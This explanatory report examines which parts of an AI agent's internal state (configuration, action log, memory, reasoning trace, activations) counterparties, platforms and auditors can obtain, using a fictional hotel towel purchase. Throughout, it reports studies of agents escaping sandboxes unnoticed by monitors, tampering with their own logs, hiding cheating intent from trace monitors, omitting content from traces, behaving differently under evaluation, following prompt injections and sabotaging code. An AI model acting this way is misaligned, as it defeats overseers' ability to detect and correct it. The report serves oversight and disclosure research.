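# How much of an AI agent's memory, reasoning and activations counterparties, platforms and auditors should see

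## What an agent's internal state consists of, and who asks to see it

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps on someone's behalf, using a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) to choose each step. It may search the web, write to people or other agents, run code and spend money. Its internal state consists of the records it accumulates as it works and the numbers that the neural network computes. The records include the agent's instructions, notes from earlier jobs, a list of its actions and the text it wrote while reaching a decision.

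People who deal with an agent often have good reason to want to see some of that state. A seller may want to know whether the agent has authority to buy, and an investigator may want to know why a purchase went wrong. There may be no employee to ask. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that run transactions across organisational boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. Checking only the final result doesn't help much either, because the risks of such a system depend on the whole path it took, as *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) argues.

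But the same records contain secrets belonging to the person the agent serves, third parties whose details ended up in its notes, and the company that built the model. Anyone who sets the terms of disclosure has to weigh those secrets against what an outsider needs to know, which is easier if they know what each kind of record contains and who has it.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to buy its supplies. (The hotel and its figures are fictional.) The hotel is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. The hotel rents the agent from a small software firm, the operator, which pays a model developer for access to a commercial language model and wrote the program around it. The model runs on a cloud host's computers, and the host may be the same company as the developer. The agent shops on a wholesale marketplace, which is a platform,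 meaning a marketplace, website or service that decides which agents may operate on it. There it meets the sales agent of a linen supplier. The supplier is the counterparty, meaning the person, firm or agent on the other side of a deal.

The agent has a configuration before it has any task. It consists of the model, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before everything else), the tools the agent can call and the permissions that go with them. The hotel's agent can search the marketplace, send messages, read the hotel's stock list and pay from one account. Its system prompt caps the price of a bath towel at £9 and requires a manager's approval for any order above £5,000.

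In February the deputy housekeeper asks for 600 bath towels by 1 March. The software adds the request to the action log, a dated list of what came in, which tools the agent called and what they returned. The agent opens its memory, where it keeps notes from one job to the next. It finds that last year's cheap towels frayed, that a mill offered £7.20 a towel in the autumn and asked the hotel to keep the price confidential, and that the head housekeeper is on sick leave until April. The mill and the head housekeeper are third parties, meaning that their information is in the agent's records but they are neither principal nor counterparty.

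Next the model writes a reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action (researchers also call it the chain of thought). Here the model might note that the hotel reopens on 1 March, so the delivery can't be late, that the ceiling is £9 but the mill's £7.20 suggests a fair price, and that £6.80 would be a good opening bid. The agent searches the marketplace, and the log records the query and a list of four sellers. It bids £6.80 to the linen supplier, whose sales agent asks for £8.40. After two more rounds, with new reasoning before each, they settle on £7.80. The total is £4,680, below the limit in the configuration, so the agent pays without asking anyone. The log now holds every message and the receipt. Finally, the agent saves a note in memory that the supplier lowered its price after being offered payment within seven days.

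Activations underlie the text at every one of these steps. They are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. If, for example, a model has 60 processing stages and each yields 8,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), a single token produces 480,000 numbers, and an order that takes 10,000 tokens produces 4.8 billion. Nobody can read these like a document, but any use the model makes of the mill's £7.20 price passes through them, whether or not the price appears in the reasoning trace.

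These five layers, or kinds of internal state, overlap a good deal. By the end of the order, the reasoning trace also contains the £9 ceiling from the configuration and the mill's confidential price. The supplier's bargaining habits have moved from the log into memory, where they will be available when the hotel next buys from a competitor. So a rule that keeps one layer private but opens another may protect very little.

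### Who holds each layer

A record can only come from someone who has it. In the hotel's case the holdings look like this:

| Layer | Who holds it | Who can show it in readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The operator has the system prompt, tools and permissions; the developer has the model itself | The operator, except for proof of which model ran |
| Action log | The operator; the marketplace, the supplier and the bank have their own records of the same events | Each of them, for its own part |
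| Memory | The operator, or the developer where it hosts the agent | Whoever stores the notes |
| Reasoning trace | The operator has an encrypted copy; the developer has the key | The developer; the operator can show a summary if it asked for one |
| Activations | The developer or cloud host, while the computation lasts | The developer |

The operator does not fully know even the agent's configuration. It can show the system prompt and the list of tools, but it knows the model only by the name it requests from the developer's API, the interface through which the operator's program sends text and receives replies. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended use and test results, but as Otsuka and colleagues stress, a model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

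The operator's software carries out the tool calls, so it is well placed to log them. The log is also the only layer that outsiders already have parts of, since the supplier kept the messages and the bank recorded the payment.

Where an agent's memory is stored depends on the product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a memory tool in which the model requests file operations, and the operator's application executes them and determines where the files are stored. Anthropic also describes a workplace version of Claude that stores its notes from one-to-one conversations with the organisation's workspace rather than the user's own account. A request for those notes would more naturally go to the employer than to the employee who had the conversation.

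### What the operator does not have

Most operators can see less of an agent's reasoning trace than a requester might assume. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The operator can get a summary written by a second model, but on Claude 5 and later models it must opt in. OpenAI also withholds the raw text from its API customers and supplies summaries on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement for the Gemini models. Amazon's cloud service also returns Claude's full reasoning only in encrypted form, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. An operator that never switched summaries on would have no readable reasoning to produce in a dispute about the towels.

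Operators used to get more of a model's thinking. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead. For a while, Anthropic told customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team, according to an older guide, *extended thinking*.

The operator now receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The developer's servers do not always keep a conversation open between requests, and some customers have arranged for the developer to retain nothing. In those cases, the operator's program has to store the whole transcript, including the reasoning the model needs to continue, and send it back with each request. Encryption lets the program do this without being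 able to read or alter the reasoning.

After the towel order, the operator may have the only surviving copy of the encrypted trace while the developer has the only key, so both companies would have to cooperate to produce a readable version. The linen supplier could not read the encrypted text if it were passed on. OpenAI's API also discards reasoning items that arrive from a different organisation, to guard against distillation (training one model on another's output).

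Activations are even harder for an operator to obtain. The replies described in the developers' guides contain text, summaries, encrypted reasoning and token counts, but no activations. Activations are computed on the developer's or cloud host's machines and are normally lost when the computation ends, unless someone saves them. The developer can read them as they are produced. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, small classifiers that detect particular patterns in activations, as the first level of the company's internal monitoring. Someone with the model and the complete text could also recompute the activations, at least approximately, by running the model on that text again. But the complete text includes the raw reasoning trace, which the operator can't read.

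An operator that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines is not subject to these limits. A contributor to the developer-forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning. An operator that runs it could also record its activations. Whether it makes sense to demand reasoning or activations therefore depends partly on which model the operator chose, perhaps long before anyone asked to see them.

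The cloud host owns the machines but has no legitimate reason to read the data that passes through them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a running program so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. A program inside a TEE could examine the hotel's records on the cloud host's computers without exposing them to the host's staff. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running in a TEE. A distant party, such as the linen supplier, can check the signature instead of trusting the operator to say what the code is.

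### Who asks, and what they want to know

An agent's principal, its counterparty, the platform, an auditor, a regulator or an injured party may ask to see its internal state. They usually want to know whether the agent is authorised, whether it is what it claims to be, whether it has hidden instructions, or what it did.

Before shipping anything, the linen supplier mainly wants to know that the agent has the authority to commit the hotel to £4,680. It would be satisfied by a verifiable grant of authority traceable to a principal with legal standing, which Otsuka and colleagues call a delegated identity. Many agents cannot offer one. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the password-like strings that programs present to each other. The supplier cannot tell from a shared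 key which agent is using it.

The marketplace's operator wants to know whether the agent that turns up today is the one it admitted last month. Two agents can share a model but have quite different system prompts, and one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies. Otsuka and colleagues therefore treat the model, the configured agent, the running copy and the delegated authority as separate kinds of identity, so a credential for one does not establish the others.

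Both the supplier and the marketplace may worry that the agent has hidden instructions, such as to collect quotes only to show them to a rival seller, or to post false reviews. This is harder to check than the other three questions. A short extract can show that a permission exists, but to show that there are no further instructions, a person or trusted program has to go through the entire configuration and memory. Asking the agent is no substitute for this search. Green found that GPT and Claude models with no system prompt from their developer would invent a plausible one when he pressed them.

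An auditor is an outside body that examines an agent or its developer and reports to others. It can read the agent's records on behalf of people who should not see them. How far it must look inside the model, beyond inputs and outputs, is a separate question.

The hotel mainly wants to know what the agent did with the hotel's money and whether it followed the hotel's instructions. Although the hotel is the principal, it may hold none of the records and have to ask the operator. It cares about monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, reasoning and other evidence. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), good monitoring should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,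 2026) reports that operators and developers now commonly have a second language model review an agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. It also finds that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening.

A regulator's requests have the force of law and are mostly for documentation, incident records and evidence of compliance. An injured party asks only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent had revealed the mill's confidential price of £7.20 while haggling with the linen supplier. The mill, which had no part in that sale, would want to see that one message from the log, and perhaps the reasoning before it, to find out whether the agent gave the price away as a bargaining tactic.

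Raza and colleagues list different audiences: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties. They assign affected third parties a route to recourse and aggregate information about a system's behaviour, though the aggregate information would be of little use to the mill. Their list also doesn't treat the counterparty or the platform as separate audiences. Both are independent parties that often have to decide quickly whether to deal with the agent.

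### The four choices that fix a tier

A tier is a level of disclosure, and four choices fix it: the layer, the form, the requester and the condition.

The form of a disclosure can matter as much as the layer it comes from. Suppose the supplier asks about the agent's authority to spend, which is part of the configuration. The operator could hand over the full record, including the system prompt, which would reveal the £9 ceiling. If the supplier saw this before the haggling ended, it could hold out for up to £1.20 more per towel, or £720 on the order. A redacted extract would show the permissions with the ceiling blacked out. An answer to one question would only confirm that the agent may commit the hotel to £4,680. A signed proof would add a digital signature to that answer, so the supplier need not rely on the agent's word.

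The condition sets when the requester may see the material and what it must do in return. The supplier might get its signed proof before every sale, with no other requirement. The marketplace might get a redacted extract of the action log only after a complaint, covering just the disputed order. An auditor might read the full memory under a duty of confidence. Five layers, four forms and six requesters give 120 combinations even without counting conditions, though most serve no purpose.

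The layers and the four choices are this report's own scheme, not an established standard. Raza and colleagues sort an agent's records into seven kinds: intent, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies and outcomes. They propose bundling much of this into a signed packet for each decision, with different views for different audiences, and leave trials in deployed systems to future work. They classify records by subject, but for terms of disclosure it seems more useful to classify them by who holds them, because a plan may sit in the action log, which the operator can open, or in the reasoning trace, which it often cannot. The hotel's software firm could not honestly sign up to a tier that gave the marketplace the raw reasoning behind every order unless it first moved to an open-weight model or won the developer's agreement.

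## What each layer tells the person who reads it

Demanding access to a layer is useful only to the extent that the layer can answer the reader's question. If the software firm gave the linen supplier everything it holds on the towel order, the supplier would learn a great deal about the hotel but might still not have its answer. The configuration doesn't show whether the agent follows its instructions, and the action log doesn't show why the agent bid £6.80.

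### Configuration

An agent's configuration is the best evidence of what it is allowed to do. A supplier who wants to know whether the hotel's agent can commit £4,680 will find the answer in its permissions, and little else in the agent's records is relevant.

The reader needs to know how each limit is enforced. The rule that a manager must approve orders above £5,000 could be a check in the operator's program, in which case a larger payment fails without approval. It could also be a sentence in the system prompt, in which case it holds only as long as the model follows it. A redacted extract with the line "approval required above £5,000" would look the same in both cases.

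An innocent system prompt doesn't rule out a hidden instruction, because instructions also reach an agent by other routes. The deputy housekeeper's request arrived as a message, memory can hold wishes someone expressed months ago, and a web page may contain text that someone planted to redirect any agent that reads it (an attack called prompt injection).

The configuration also doesn't rule out conduct that nobody asked for. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes an AISI evaluation in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, invented identities to influence the project's maintainer and then tried to hide what it had done. The test deliberately gave the agent internet access and left out the developer's usual filters against cyber misuse. A reader of the configuration would have learned that the agent could reach the internet, but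 not what it would do there.

### Action log

The log shows what happened, and outsiders can check parts of it against their own records. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs, reasoning traces and other records, and that current systems still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, the company's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

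But a log doesn't record the reasons for an action. The hotel's log shows a bid of £6.80 but not that the mill's confidential price prompted it. Each action in a series can also look ordinary on its own. AISI tested this in work it published in December 2026, and 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers. The researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitoring program checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI hasn't disclosed, did so in 32% of its attempts, and no earlier model had reached 15%.

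These figures leave out the runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs across the whole test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the models were explicitly told to escape, and the monitor was watching for escapes. A marketplace that skims the logs of thousands of agents without looking for anything specific would presumably do worse. Logs seem much better suited to a dispute, where the reader already knows which order to look at.

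How much a monitor catches depends on both the monitor and the agent. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) argues that measuring this could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

A reader also has to trust the log. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, though their reasoning remained transparent when they did. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. For the hotel, that would mean at least that the agent can write to the log only through the operator's program. The supplier's copy of the messages would be a second check, because neither the agent nor the operator can alter it.

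### Memory

Memory shows what an agent will take into its next job. The linen supplier could learn from it that the hotel's agent keeps notes on how the supplier bargains, and a rival of the supplier could learn how to get the same discount. Memory can also preserve instructions that exist nowhere else. For example, a manager might have told the agent last summer to pass every quote it received to a friend's firm. If the instruction never entered the system prompt and the operator deletes its logs after 90 days, a note in memory might be the only trace of it.

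Omissions are harder to judge. The agent kept what was likely to be useful later, so its notes probably don't mention the three sellers it passed over or a search that failed. It may also have overwritten an older note. A missing entry therefore proves very little unless the operator keeps every earlier version of the memory, and a requester would have to ask about those versions separately.

The notes that do exist may be wrong or out of date. The agent recorded that the supplier lowered its price after being offered payment within seven days. The order is right, but the supplier may have lowered its price because the month was ending. The note about the head housekeeper's sick leave will still be there in May unless something removes it.

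When AISI asked models about tasks on which they had tried to cheat, even those that acknowledged the action often described it as allowed. The researchers thought some of this could be genuine misunderstanding. They tested answers to questions, not stored notes, but a note about a finished job is also a model's account of what it did, so it may well have the same weakness. If the mill read in the agent's memory that the agent "kept supplier prices confidential", it would still need the messages in the log to find out whether that was true. Memory is most useful for helping an investigator decide which log entries to open.

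### The case for reading reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can supply what the other records lack, which is a reason. If the agent gave away the mill's price of £7.20, the log can show the message, but only the trace might contain a sentence about using the mill's offer to push the supplier down. (Whoever reads the trace gets the hotel's private data along with the reason.)

The best-known argument for relying on traces is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from most of the leading AI developers and several safety organisations. The argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of stages in one direction. A result from a late stage can reach an earlier one only if the model writes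 it down as text and then reads it. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to go through the written trace. The trace serves as the model's working memory, and because models learn from human language, people can by default understand it.

This applies only to tasks hard enough that a model has to write out its reasoning. Models often do so on easier tasks too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this a useful habit that may not last.

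Reasoning text can also be revealing because developers commonly reward a model only for its final answer. The model gets no reward for making its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may contain things that training has removed from the answer. Korbak and colleagues give examples from earlier experiments, including "Let's hack" and, from a model that had followed a prompt injection, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a case like the second, a supplier's bank would see the transfer but not the reason for it.

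OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading reasoning traces can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The paper behind that page, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the model's behaviour and check whether a monitor can detect this from the trace. A process test uses problems that have few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. In an outcome-property test, the result establishes some fact, such as whether the model completed a secret side task, and the monitor has to infer that fact from the trace. The paper also reports that monitors do better when they can put follow-up questions to the model, which someone who receives only a saved trace can't do.

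Korbak and colleagues warn that a benign reasoning trace is not strong evidence of safety. A trace is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, and the incriminating part may be missing even from a long one. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning.

### What models no longer need to write

Early in 2026 the evidence still looked fairly reassuring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing it all in lowercase. The idea was that a model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor either. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Some wrote in the trace that they were not following the instruction, but still did not follow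 it. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their traces was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

Two months later, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, assessed how AI oversight was likely to change, partly using 25 expert interviews. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked the relevant properties when it tested unreleased models, and in December Taylor and colleagues reported that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

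One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty estimated as the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider set of tasks and separately estimates that the length of task Astra completes half the time is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

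AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words remained difficult. AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looks for causes of this in four places: pretraining (the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text), network design, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the use of text that other models wrote. The researchers tracked how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains.

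Unwritten reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to bring this number down, because it is what pretraining is for. If unwritten reasoning comes with it, then traces become less complete as a by-product of making models better, without anyone intending it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

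Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same stages several times before writing each token. Such a model can take more consecutive steps between tokens, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the trace.

OpenAI reports that the second measure, control over the trace, can rise with reinforcement learning and with training on model-written text. But in the March study, one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, so the effect evidently isn't always in the same direction. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

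The developers agree with AISI in their own reports on their newest models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests) on "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. The monitorability score reflects how much incriminating information the trace contains when the model misbehaves, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model behaves worse. OpenAI says that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be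 largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

That last point is reassuring about elaborate crimes but much less so about ordinary bargaining. An attack on a company's network may need thousands of steps, and a model would probably still have to write many of them down. Haggling over a bulk order of towels takes a person only a few minutes. Maths and bargaining are different skills, but a model that can solve, without notes, a maths problem that takes a person 40 minutes can presumably also take a confidential price into account without mentioning it. Most of what a counterparty would look for in a trace is reasoning on this small scale.

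The value of a clean trace can be put in numbers. Suppose that 5% of agents in some market misuse confidential prices, and that an honest agent's trace never suggests misuse. If a misbehaving agent mentions the misuse in 60% of cases, a clean trace lowers the probability of misuse from 5% to 2.1%, since

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.021.

In a hypothetical case where an agent's reasoning trace mentions only 20% of misuse, a clean trace lowers the probability of misuse slightly, to 4.0%. That is hardly worth the time spent reading it. But an incriminating trace is informative however rare it is, so an investigator has a better reason to ask for traces than a supplier who hopes to find nothing in them.

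If the operator can show only a summary of the model's reasoning trace, the summary will omit whatever the model left out of the trace, and it may omit more.

### How demanding a trace can spoil it

Traces are informative partly because nobody has rewarded models for making them look good. Korbak and colleagues warn that training the reasoning text directly, even just to shorten it or keep offensive content out, might make it less faithful to how a model reaches its decisions. In an experiment they cite, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. The model kept cheating but hid its intent.

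Training by reward makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. A penalty on the trace applies when the model mentions cheating, so the model can avoid it equally well by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Anyone who looked only at the traces of a model that did the latter would think it had improved.

Counterparties might create the same pressure if they preferred agents with reassuring traces, but this is an inference, because the evidence comes from a training experiment and not from a market. The effect would be less direct, since a supplier that turns an agent away over an alarming trace doesn't change the model's parameters. But the operator wants its deals to go through, so it could switch to whichever model and system prompt produced the most reassuring traces. A developer might also train its next model on records of completed deals, or on ratings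 from satisfied customers. Either practice would reward reassuring text whatever the agent had actually done, and after a few rounds the supplier would be reading text selected largely for how well it reassures.

Korbak and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2025. If developers showed traces to users, the users could notice and report problems, but developers might then feel strong pressure to train the traces to "look safe" and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble. The paper doesn't recommend for or against showing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end this visibility into a model's reasoning. The brief leaves open whether training the trace might sometimes be worth that loss, since rewarding good reasoning steps could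 make models safer in other ways.

Telling agents that their reasoning is monitored may change what they write, even without any training. In OpenAI's tests, according to 凤凰网, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored. In the March study, telling models about monitoring slightly increased their control over the trace. A marketplace that announced it would read every agent's trace might see traces get shorter that same day.

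If a marketplace admits agents based on their traces, every operator has a reason to make those traces read better. Operators have much less reason to do this if an investigator opens a trace after a complaint, or if an auditor reads a sample and the developer keeps the results out of training.

Training can also make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training phase that rewards a trace C for its mutual information with the model's output Y:

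I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is known. The reward is therefore high when a reader can learn a lot from the trace about what the model will do. It requires no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular reader. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces they had deliberately made less informative in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. The result is promising, but only whoever trains the model can use the method. A trace could also predict the output very well and still omit the motive. For example, "bid £6.80" predicts the bid perfectly but doesn't mention the mill.

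### Linear probes

If a model can reason without writing, the remaining place to look is its activations. The tool that needs the least compute is a linear probe, which turns the activations into a single score. In principle, a developer could build one to detect when an agent's statement conflicts with its own information, such as when a sales agent claims to have 600 towels in stock after reading that it has 200.

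The developer starts by collecting examples of both kinds, perhaps 1,000 conversations in which an agent describes its stock truthfully and 1,000 in which it doesn't. It runs the model on each and saves the activations from one processing stage. In the model imagined earlier, that would be a list h of 8,000 numbers per token. It then looks for 8,000 weights w and one constant b such that the score

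s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₀₀₀h₈₀₀₀ + b

comes out high for the false statements and low for the true ones. The usual method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change.

Next, the developer tests the probe on conversations held out of the training set and picks a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest conversations exceed. While the agent runs, the developer scores each token, usually averages the scores over the whole answer, and raises an alarm if the result is above the threshold. This takes a few thousand multiplications per token, far fewer than running the model requires.

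The probe produces a number whose meaning depends on the examples used to train it. If every false statement in the training set came from an agent instructed to lie, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction. It could then miss an agent that lies without one and flag an agent that received the instruction but told the truth. The true and false examples may also differ in tone or length, and the probe may respond to that. Its weights fit only one stage of one model, so someone has to rebuild and retest it when the operator changes models.

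False alarms are a problem whenever the thing to detect is rare. In a marketplace with 100,000 orders, 100 of them deceitful, a probe that catches 90% of the deceitful orders and raises false alarms on 1% of the honest ones would flag 90 deceitful orders and 999 honest ones. About 11 in 12 alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only causes a second program to read the conversation, but it would be wrong to treat an alarm as a finding against a trader. A linen supplier that received a "deception score" of 0.93 would need to know the false-alarm rate, the type of examples used to develop the probe and the rate of deceit among similar orders before it could use the score.

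But probes can check a trace. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing whether the words a trace monitor treats as important can also be identified as important by examining the model's internals. The two kinds of evidence aren't wholly independent. In Bakker and Anwar's experiments, training that made traces more informative also helped probes predict unsafe responses.

### Turning activations into text

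A probe can detect only a property that someone chose in advance. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in words without a list of things to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) sets out the method, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains it for a wider audience.

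The researchers make three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, writes a short text about one activation. The third, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from that text alone. The researchers train the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. They use the reconstruction to score the text because nobody has a correct description of the activation to compare it with. A text that leaves out most of what the activation encodes should lead to a poor reconstruction.

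In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the text produced from its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model had reached the end of the line, so it had apparently planned its rhyme. There is some evidence that such texts capture something the model uses. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that Anthropic edited some of the texts, fed the changes back into the model and saw its output change. Dubach points out that this supports those particular examples but doesn't amount to a complete reading of the model.

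In the audit exercise that matters most for disclosure, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data behind it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

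That is at least a fourfold improvement, but at least 85% of attempts still failed. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously. The result suggests that access to activations can help an expert auditor find something that other methods miss, and that a report of "nothing found" would be weak evidence that nothing is there.

The texts can also be false. One wrongly described the conversation as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can catch this sort of error by reading the conversation, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The scoring offers only partial protection, because it measures how close the reconstruction is, not whether each sentence is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many texts, and try to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting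 them. If an operator showed the mill a single decoded sentence to prove that its agent had not used the £7.20 price, the mill would be right to ignore it.

Computing demands also limit the method. Training the tool requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the tool then writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. At 300 tokens each, describing just one activation per token of the hotel's 10,000-token order would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the tool over every token of a long transcript, so an auditor would have to choose a few moments in an order, such as the message in which the mill's price came up.

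An auditor may also want this evidence to find out how far to trust its own tests. Models can suspect that a scenario is a test, and may behave differently because of it. Sometimes they write this down. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. At other times the trace doesn't mention it. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, it found signs of this suspicion in the decoded activations 16% of the time, although the model never put it into words. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data for training. These percentages depend on a tool that sometimes invents things, but the contrast between tests and real use is large. An auditor with only the traces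 might have taken good behaviour in the destructive-action test at face value.

Suppliers and marketplaces can see hardly any of this, because the developer controls the activations of a commercial model. Anthropic has released the tool's code and trained versions for several open models, so an operator running one of those models could let an auditor try it. But as people rely more on such readings, the readings may come under the same pressure as written traces. Dubach worries that if developers reward models for activations that decode into harmless-looking text, the models will learn to satisfy the reader.

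## What the records must keep confidential, and for whom

The confidential information in an agent's records belongs to different parties, and none of them can waive the others' interests. The hotel may show its own price ceiling to anyone, but it can't consent on behalf of the head housekeeper, whose sick leave is in the agent's memory. Neither the hotel nor the housekeeper can release the developer's raw traces.

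### What an agent owes its principal

Human agents have a clear duty of confidentiality. Section 8.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US agency law, forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or those of a third party. A purchasing manager who told the linen supplier about the £9 ceiling in return for a favour would breach this duty. A manager who used the hotel's notes to buy towels for a competitor would also breach it, even if the competitor never saw the notes.

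An AI agent can't owe this duty itself. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the duty has to rest on a person or company. The operator is the obvious candidate, but it is legally the hotel's agent only if it has agreed to act on the hotel's behalf and under the hotel's control. A firm that rents out software might deny having agreed to that. If the contract had a confidentiality clause, the hotel wouldn't need to prove that the operator was its agent. Even so, legal scholars have begun to apply agency law to AI agents. Noam Kolt, for example, discusses the agent's duty to keep its principal informed, and notes that this becomes difficult when nobody can fully interpret a model's decisions.

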